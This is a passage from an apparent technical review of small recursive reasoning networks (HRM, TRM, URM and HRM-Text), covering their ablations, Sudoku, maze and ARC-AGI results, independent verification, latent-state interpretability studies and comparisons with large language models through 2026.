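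The version with one latent feature had to hold the answer and the intermediate work in the same vectors. It scored 15.5 points lower than the version with two, but still beat HRM comfortably. This fits Ge and colleagues' finding that a single state is enough to match HRM on Sudoku, but it also suggests that a second state helps once the rest of the training works better. The version with seven features, which kept y and a separate z for each of the six updates, also did worse than the version with two.

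The advantage of two layers over four is more surprising, since larger networks usually generalise better. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes it to the larger network overfitting on very little data. Adding capacity through specialised sub-networks, known as a mixture of experts, made generalisation much worse. She says she has no theory to explain why recursion helps so much more than a larger, deeper network.

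She ran all these ablations on Sudoku. She repeated only the comparison between attention and no attention on the other benchmarks, where the result reversed.

### Results on the four benchmarks

| System | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM with attention | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| TRM without attention | 87.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |

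The version without attention, which was best at Sudoku, failed every maze. Jolicoeur-Martineau suggests that it failed because it has too much capacity on large grids and lacks suitable built-in assumptions. It has 5 million parameters on Sudoku and 19 million on mazes, while the version with attention has 7 million. TRM's best results come from two different architectures. It is unknown whether the other choices that helped on Sudoku, such as using two layers or a single network, help on ARC-AGI.

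The attention version beat HRM on all four benchmarks with about a quarter of the parameters, excluding the table of puzzle-ID vectors. The gains are large on Sudoku and mazes but small on ARC-AGI. The 2.8-point gain on ARC-AGI-2 is equivalent to about three of the 120 public tasks. McGovern later trained an almost identical TRM, with n = 4, that scored 10% on the same tasks, and attributed the improvement to chance in training. If so, two training runs of TRM can differ on ARC-AGI-2 by almost as much as TRM and HRM do.

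Training for Sudoku took less than 36 hours on one L40S, a data-centre graphics processor, and training for mazes took less than 24 hours on four. The ARC-AGI runs took about three days on four of the more powerful H100s.

### Verification and the paper prize

ARC Prize retrained TRM from the published code and reported 40% on ARC-AGI-1, at $1.76 a task, and 6.2% on ARC-AGI-2, at $2.10 a task. ARC Prize used n = 4 instead of the paper's 6. McGovern, who also used n = 4 unintentionally, traces the value to a change in TRM's code repository.

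The model card with these scores doesn't name the test set. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, the foundation runs and verifies results on the semi-private tasks, so the fairest comparison is probably with HRM's verified 32% and 2%. If so, TRM leads by about eight tasks out of 100 on ARC-AGI-1 and five out of 120 on ARC-AGI-2. This is decent evidence that TRM improves on HRM, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

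TRM was small but not especially cheap to test, because each verification run included 20 to 30 hours of training on eight H100s. By December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 a task (ARC Prize, 2025), about six times TRM's score for almost the same price.

"Less is More" won the competition's $50,000 first prize for papers, out of 90 submissions. The winning team, NVARC, used an improved TRM as one of three main components in its top-scoring entry, along with synthetic training data and an updated version of a 2024 prizewinner.

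*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) places TRM and HRM among methods that train a network from scratch for a specific task, "using only examples of that task". This is true of CompressARC, but TRM is a single network trained on hundreds of tasks at once.

### What the verified network depends on

In December 2025, *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* examined the checkpoint, or saved network, that ARC Prize had released after its verification. Antonio Roye-Azar and colleagues first measured the effect of voting on the 400 public evaluation tasks. The network's first answer was correct on 40.00% of tasks with a vote over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, and on 29.25% with a single run on the original grid. These pass@1 scores count only one answer per task, while Jolicoeur-Martineau's 44.6% allowed two.

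TRM is fast enough to make so many votes practical. It took 31.9 milliseconds per grid on an H100, so 1,000 copies run one after another would take about half a minute. The same group's fine-tuned version of the language model Llama 3 8B took 4.17 seconds per grid, or nearly 70 minutes for 1,000. The Llama model solved only about 2% of the tasks, but its training was deliberately basic, so the comparison is more informative about speed than about what language models can do.

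Roye-Azar and colleagues then replaced each puzzle's ID with a blank or random one. Accuracy fell from 40.00% to zero in both cases, even with all 1,000 votes. This follows from the design, in which the ID is the network's only source of information about the rule.

The result therefore confirms that the network uses the ID but doesn't show how the rule is stored. Roye-Azar and colleagues hypothesize that the ID works as a key that retrieves a task-specific program, which the shared network then runs. McGovern found that training only the new ID vectors gives a score near zero, which is evidence against the simplest version of this hypothesis.

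They also write that "evaluation IDs do not overlap with training IDs". Taken literally, this conflicts with the commands that ARC Prize published with the checkpoint, which include the evaluation tasks in the training data. The network could hardly score 40% without training on those tasks' IDs, since it scores zero when given the wrong IDs. The statement may mean only that evaluation tasks have different IDs from the tasks in ARC-AGI's own training set. The conclusion they draw from it, that the model has not simply memorised the test answers, still holds because the training data does not include those answers.

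In another experiment, Roye-Azar and colleagues decoded the network's answer after each recursion step, again using the full vote. Accuracy was already 38.25% after the first step and reached 40.50% after the fourth and last. Extending the run to six steps did not change it. They conclude that the network behaves much like a single-pass system with light corrections. The small differences after the second step are probably noise, since the same checkpoint scored 40.00% in the voting experiment and 40.50% here.

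The implications for the outer loop are less clear. The paper calls the four steps "latent cycles", which matches the checkpoint's n = 4 and not the limit of 16 passes. If the steps are updates of z, the experiment shows that few are needed within a cycle, but not how many full passes the network needs. Either way, the finding concerns one checkpoint on ARC-AGI-1, where HRM had also gained little from extra passes at test time.

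### Adapting TRM to new tasks

TRM's original training took far more computation than the 2025 competition allowed. Each entry had 12 hours on four L4s, a much weaker type of processor. McGovern estimated that this was about one thirty-second of the computation TRM needed. Training from scratch within the limit would have scored near zero, so McGovern trained a network in advance and used the competition time to adapt it.

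The advance training took 48 hours on four H100s and covered 1,280 public tasks. The resulting network reached 10% on the public evaluation set. In the competition, the program gave each hidden task, and each altered copy of it, a new ID vector that started at the average of the old ones. It then trained on the hidden tasks' demonstration pairs for 12,500 steps, compared with more than 700,000 in the advance training. It updated only the new vectors for roughly the first quarter of these steps, then all the weights. The final vote used 256 or 512 copies per task, and the choice made little difference.

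The best entry scored 6.67% (8 out of 120) on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. Other entries used the same pretrained network with small changes to the procedure, and scored as low as 3.33%. McGovern also tried doubling the length of pretraining and adding some tasks, which gave 4.25%, a difference that could be due to chance. He also tried pretraining for much longer on only 230 hard tasks. This gave 1.27%, so the easier public tasks may have taught the network something useful.

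With this work, a task no longer has to be part of the original training run. TRM still cannot infer a rule from demonstrations and apply it immediately, so a new task needs its own vectors and further training that changes the whole network.

McGovern also looked for a way to shrink the table of ID vectors. The vectors for altered copies of one task differed from each other about as much as the vectors for unrelated tasks did. McGovern then gave all copies of a task one shared vector and encoded the rotation, flip or recolouring separately. For 1,000 tasks with 1,000 copies each, this reduced the table from about 512 million parameters to about 512,000, but the resulting networks performed worse.

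## December 2025 to autumn 2026: how the models reach answers, and what improved on them

In January 2026, Ren and Liu tested HRM on Sudokus that were complete except for one row or a single cell. HRM could solve 55% of some of the hardest Sudokus available, yet it often failed on these. Sometimes it had the right answer after a pass or two and then changed it to a wrong one. It kept a correct answer only about 75% of the time. In rarer cases, it got a puzzle with a single empty cell wrong at every pass. HRM predicts all 81 cells afresh on each pass, and nothing in its design forces it to copy the given digits, so it can overwrite the clues.

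### Stuck puzzles and sudden solutions

On puzzles as hard as the ones in training, HRM did seem to reach the fixed point that its one-step gradient assumes, because further passes did not change the answer once it had solved a puzzle. Ren and Liu think that HRM fails on easy puzzles because it gets so little practice with them. Every training puzzle is very hard, and every pass is trained to produce the finished grid directly. HRM works from a nearly solved grid only when an earlier pass has produced one, which rarely happens until late in training. Ren and Liu therefore added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the missing digits filled in. The failures on easy puzzles disappeared, and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

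Ren and Liu also tracked HRM's error on single hard puzzles, pass by pass. The error fell quickly at first, stayed almost level for many passes, and then either dropped suddenly to zero or stayed level until the run ended. They plotted the latent state along the two directions in which it varied most. In some runs it went straight to the solution, and in others it wandered without settling. In the rest, it settled near a point that decoded to a wrong grid, and either stayed there or later jumped to the solution.

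Such a false fixed point attracts nearby states just as the true one does. Ren and Liu took one puzzle that had both and started the network from many positions around the two points. It reached the solution in one or two passes when it started closer to the true point, but when it started closer to the false point, it stayed there for many passes or permanently.

They suggest that a false fixed point is a grid that breaks few rules but can't be repaired by small changes. To measure this, they counted the conflicts in a grid:

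E = Σ max(count − 1, 0)

The sum runs over every digit in every row, column and box. A row with two 5s adds 1, and a legal grid scores 0. E rose slightly between the false point and the true one before falling to zero. Ren and Liu say it would be premature to conclude that HRM minimises this count.

### More guesses, more solutions

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is "guessing" instead of reasoning. In their account, it settles on the first fixed point it reaches and has no way to leave a wrong one. If so, more guesses should help. A trained HRM always gives the same answer to the same input, so they varied both the input and the model. They relabelled the digits to make nine equivalent copies of each puzzle, and they ran ten checkpoints saved about 1,000 training steps apart. The final answer was the most common one among the runs that halted within the limit.

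| Vote over | Original training, % solved | With easier puzzles added, % solved |
|---|---|---|
| No vote | 55.0 | 59.9 |
| Ten checkpoints | 64.2 | 79.3 |
| Relabelled copies | 73.2 | 78.4 |
| Both | 85.4 | 96.9 |

TRM scored 87.4% without a vote, so the 96.9% is not directly comparable with it. Running every checkpoint on every copy takes around 100 runs per puzzle.

The improvement is also weaker evidence for guessing than it appears, because voting helps any system whose mistakes vary from run to run, including one that works through a problem step by step. The improvement does show that HRM often fails on one version of a puzzle and solves an equivalent one, so its failures depend a lot on the path its latent state takes as well as on the puzzle's difficulty.

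The guessing account fits mazes less well. HRM found nearly all its maze solutions in the first few passes, so there was seldom a long wait followed by a jump. Its main problem was moving away from correct answers after reaching them. Voting across ten checkpoints raised accuracy from 74.5% to 92.1%, while swapping the start and goal to make an equivalent maze raised it only to 76.7%.

### The case for refinement

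Rodrigues and Kang describe HRM as performing "constraint-aware iterative refinement", which sounds like the opposite of guessing. They altered the latent states of Sapient Intelligence's released networks during a run and measured how much worse the networks performed.

On Sudoku, erasing the slow state (the H-module's) lowered cell accuracy by 6.8 points when done at the first pass and by 26.0 points at the last. Erasing the fast state (the L-module's) at any single pass lowered it by less than 1 point. Replacing the slow state at the last pass with one from a different puzzle lowered cell accuracy from 78.3% to 11.6%, close to the one cell in nine on which two unrelated solved grids would agree by chance. The same swap with the fast state had almost no effect.

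So on Sudoku, the slow state holds the developing solution, as Jolicoeur-Martineau had proposed. This partly follows from the design, because the output head reads only the slow state, and the L-module can rebuild its own state from the slow state and the puzzle.

The maze results are harder to predict from the design. Replacing the fast state with one from another maze lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points. Doing the same with the slow state had little effect until the last pass, when it lowered the share by 26 points. The fast state therefore seems to hold the route while the network is working on it. But erasing the fast state at a single pass never lowered the share by more than 4.5 points. It seems that HRM can rebuild a missing route fairly easily but has trouble correcting a wrong one.

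Rodrigues and Kang also trained a recurrent transformer with a single state. It solved 51.4% of 500 Sudokus, while a one-pass transformer trained on the same data never solved more than 0.4%. HRM solved 93 of 200 puzzles (46.5%) in another of their experiments. They report that the recurrent transformer slightly outperformed HRM, but a tie is the safer conclusion because the 51.4% comes from the best of several checkpoints, chosen using the same test puzzles, and the next checkpoint scored only 32.6%. A tie would be consistent with the 2025 ablations, in which Ge and colleagues removed the H-module without losing accuracy.

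### Smooth averages, abrupt solutions

The two accounts conflict less than their wording suggests, because Rodrigues and Kang's curves are averages over hundreds of puzzles. Suppose 100 puzzles each start with 30 wrong cells, and at every pass a tenth of the unsolved puzzles jump straight to the solution. No puzzle improves gradually, but the average number of wrong cells falls smoothly from 30 to 27, then 24.3, then 21.9. Ren and Liu also found that the average loss fell smoothly with each pass even though individual puzzles did not improve gradually.

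The same applies to some of the interventions. When Rodrigues and Kang moved a slow state from the last pass back to the third, cell accuracy rose by 0.6 points. This gain could come from gradual improvement in every puzzle or from sudden solutions in a few. The interventions show where HRM stores its solution, but not how that solution develops in any one puzzle. Ren and Liu's single-puzzle curves are better evidence of this development, though they come from selected examples.

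HRM evidently makes real progress early on and then often gets stuck, so "guessing" does not quite describe what it does either. Its error falls sharply in the first few passes before levelling off, and a blind guess at a hard Sudoku would almost never be correct.

How HRM gets stuck is less clear. Ren and Liu consider false fixed points the main limit on its Sudoku accuracy, but they don't count how often each kind of failure occurs. In Rodrigues and Kang's sample of 200 puzzles, the slow state settled when HRM succeeded, with its updates shrinking from about 3.0 to 0.09. When HRM failed, the state generally kept moving, which looks more like wandering than being trapped at a false fixed point.

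### What probes can and can't tell

To find out what information the states contain, Rodrigues and Kang next trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact about the puzzle from the latent state. At the last pass, a probe predicted with 88.3% accuracy whether a cell's digit was repeated in its row. To test whether HRM uses this information, they removed the direction the probe used. This had a small effect, about the same as removing a random direction.

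This result is a reason not to assume that HRM uses information just because a probe can read it from the state. It doesn't prove that HRM ignores the information, since the state has 512 dimensions per cell and could store the same fact in several of them. Some of the probes also show less than their accuracy suggests. One predicted whether each cell was correct with 82.5% accuracy, but HRM got 81.8% of cells right in the intervention experiments, so always predicting "correct" would have been about as accurate.

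A second method, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku cell accuracy by 3.63 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by about 3.4. Training HRM with full backpropagation within each pass increased both drops to almost 30 points, but they were still equal. These methods did not trace HRM's computation to a small set of important features.

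### The Universal Reasoning Model

*Universal Reasoning Model* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) introduced a network called URM, which aimed to improve the scores. URM runs the same four layers eight times in each forward pass and keeps the outer loop. It adds a short convolution inside each layer to mix the features of neighbouring cells. It also changes training by sending gradients through only the last six of the eight repetitions.

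URM scored 53.8% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2, both pass@1. Without the convolution, its ARC-AGI-1 score fell to 45.3%. The results table also lists 40.0% for a version without truncated gradients, but all four of that version's scores are identical to those of the plain looped transformer, so it probably lacked the convolution too. If so, the convolution added about 8.5 points and the truncation about 5.

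Gao and colleagues also compared looped and ordinary transformers with equal computation. A 32-layer ordinary transformer solved 23.75% of ARC-AGI-1, while a looped one with four layers repeated eight times solved 40.0%. This suggests that the benefit of reusing layers doesn't come only from extra computation. But the ordinary transformers may not have been trained as well as possible. Gao and colleagues' eight-layer ordinary transformer solved at most 10.63%, whereas Shakhvalieva and colleagues later got 30.75% from an eight-layer network without recurrence.

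### One change at a time

In September 2026, Shakhvalieva and colleagues set out to separate the many differences between HRM, TRM and URM. They added two tasks to the usual puzzles. In Conway's Game of Life, the network has to predict a pattern several steps ahead. In the other task, it has to find the hidden operators in an arithmetic problem. Given 3, 4, 5 and the result 35, for example, it should find that (3 + 4) × 5 works. Training used results up to 101, and the harder test used results from 102 to 201.

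They used arithmetic to test how far back the gradient should go. The forward pass always had n = 2 and T = 4. These are the final scores for some of the versions:

| Gradient passes through | Results up to 101, % solved | Results from 102 to 201, % solved |
|---|---|---|
| Last update of each module | 97.35 | 13.87 |
| Last two cycles, both fast updates | 96.34 | 71.16 |
| Last three cycles, one fast update each | 99.60 | 8.80 |
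| All four cycles, one fast update each | 99.31 | 65.53 |
| All four cycles, both fast updates | 89.08 | 59.88 |

They conclude that an intermediate length is best, but this is uncertain because the scores vary erratically and each comes from a single training run. URM's results on ARC-AGI-1 are steadier. In a two-layer version, sending the gradient through one of the eight repetitions gave 22.5%, through four to seven gave 37.75% to 39.5%, and through all eight gave 36.25%. The clearest finding is that a very short gradient path lowers scores, as TRM's Sudoku ablation had also shown.

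Shakhvalieva and colleagues compared shared and separate modules with equal parameter counts. Shared modules did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku and the Game of Life, and the two nearly tied on arithmetic.

Their final network has 13.6 million parameters and shares one module between the two states. It limits how far each update can move the fast state and learns how much of the update to apply. These changes, along with others such as added noise, made training much more repeatable. On the Game of Life, the standard deviation across three runs fell from 3.32 points to 0.11. The network solved 98.41% of Sudoku-Extreme, and its pass@2 scores were 59.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 11.67% on ARC-AGI-2.

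Recurrence seems essential for Sudoku, where the non-recurrent control scored only 18.3%. It seems helpful but not essential for ARC-AGI-1, where the control scored 33.5%, more than half the best score. The full network uses 96 times as much computation per answer as the control on Sudoku, and 48 times as much on ARC-AGI-1.

### Were the baselines retrained?

Shakhvalieva and colleagues say they retrained HRM, TRM and URM in their own code, but several of their figures make this doubtful. Their Sudoku scores for TRM (87.4%) and URM (77.6%) and their ARC-AGI-1 score for TRM (44.6%) exactly match the published ones. The 44.6% can't come from their own scoring. They count a task as solved only if every test grid is right, so a score on the 400 tasks has to be a multiple of 0.25%.

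This matters most for Sudoku, where their network trained on the full collection of millions of puzzles, while TRM scored 87.4% after training on 1,000. Wang and colleagues reported that HRM was also nearly perfect after training on the full collection. Even the new network's basic version, without most of the stabilising measures, solved 97.29%. Most of the new network's lead over TRM may therefore come from the data.

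Other baselines do look retrained, but they came out lower than in earlier work:

| Network | Who reports the score | Sudoku-Extreme | ARC-AGI-1, pass@1 | ARC-AGI-2, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | Gao and colleagues | 63.9 | 34.4 | 5.4 |
| HRM | Shakhvalieva and colleagues | 50.0 | 32.0 | 3.3 |
| TRM | Gao and colleagues | 66.8 | 40.0 | 4.6 |
| TRM | Shakhvalieva and colleagues | 87.4 | 40.0 | 2.5 |
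| URM | Gao and colleagues | 77.6 | 53.8 | 16.0 |
| URM | Shakhvalieva and colleagues | 77.6 | 49.8 | 5.8 |
| 13.6-million-parameter network | Shakhvalieva and colleagues | 98.4 | 53.0 | 10.8 |

According to its developers' figures, URM matches the newer network on ARC-AGI-1 and outscores it on ARC-AGI-2. The evidence for the newer network is stronger on arithmetic, where it solved 71.16% of the harder problems, compared with 36.2% for the best of the older designs.

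In *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026) addressed unstable states more directly by adding training terms that push the latent state towards a stable resting point. Their network solved 93.7% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles with 5 million parameters, and a version with 260,000 parameters solved 85.4%. They also changed other parts of the training, so stability may not account for the whole gain.

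### HRM-Text

In May 2026, Sapient Intelligence's *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) described a language model with 1 billion parameters and HRM's two modules. Each forward pass uses n = 3 and T = 2. The gradient goes through the last two updates early in training and the last five later. The model writes one token at a time, and its published forward pass has no outer loop, the part of HRM that ARC Prize had found most important.

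Training HRM-Text took 40 billion distinct tokens and cost about $1,500. Most language models first learn to predict ordinary text, but HRM-Text trained only on pairs of instructions and responses, and learned to predict only the responses. It scored 60.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and 84.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues call these scores competitive with those of open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, which used roughly 100 to 900 times as many training tokens.

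Much of the gain came from the training method. With equal computation, an ordinary transformer trained to predict the whole text scored 40.6% on MMLU. Training it to predict only the responses, and letting every part of the instruction draw on every other part, raised the score to 53.2%. Replacing the transformer with HRM raised it to 60.7%, about 4 points above the best alternative architecture with similar computation, which scored 56.7%.

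Wang and colleagues also tried TRM's shared module. A version with 1 billion parameters and fewer repetitions was unstable in training. A version with 600 million parameters scored about the same as an HRM of that size but needed twice the computation. Separate modules therefore have a practical advantage that they lacked on puzzles, because they hold more parameters for the same amount of computation.

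Sapient Intelligence's model card, *HRM-Text-1B*, describes the model as a starting point for further training, not a chat assistant. The model works best with a few examples in the prompt, and it is weak at coding because its training included no code datasets. The only outside test the card mentions is by an unnamed third party, who raised the model's coding scores from low single digits to around 40–50 by training it further on code. That is evidence that the model can adapt, but the test didn't check the headline results.

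### ARC-AGI in 2026

Large language models improved much faster on ARC-AGI-2 than small recursive networks. In December 2025, a system that the company Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 54% at about $30 a task, as ARC Prize verified. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon scored 52.9% for $1.90 a task, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. TRM had scored a verified 6.2% for $2.10 a task. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 83.3%, and IntuitionLabs also lists 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think and more than 95% for two systems built around existing models. GPT-5.5 followed in April with 85.0%, the top score listed in *ARC-AGI-2* from There's AI For That.

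For comparison, each ARC-AGI-2 task was solved by at least two people without special training in the human tests that Chollet and colleagues describe. The average person scored about 60%, by one of ARC Prize's figures.

Familiarity with the puzzles may have helped language models. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the benchmark's number code for colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code. ARC Prize suspects that models were trained on a lot of ARC data, and that the public and hidden tasks are similar enough for this to raise scores.

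ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaces the static grids with unfamiliar games that a system has to explore. The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, against a previous record of 7.8%. OpenAI replied that GPT-5.6 Sol could beat Opus 5 with its latest interface and two additional settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

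HRM and TRM can't attempt ARC-AGI-3 in their current form. They train on a task's solved examples and then turn one grid into another, whereas a player in this test has to discover the goal by acting and remember what happened.
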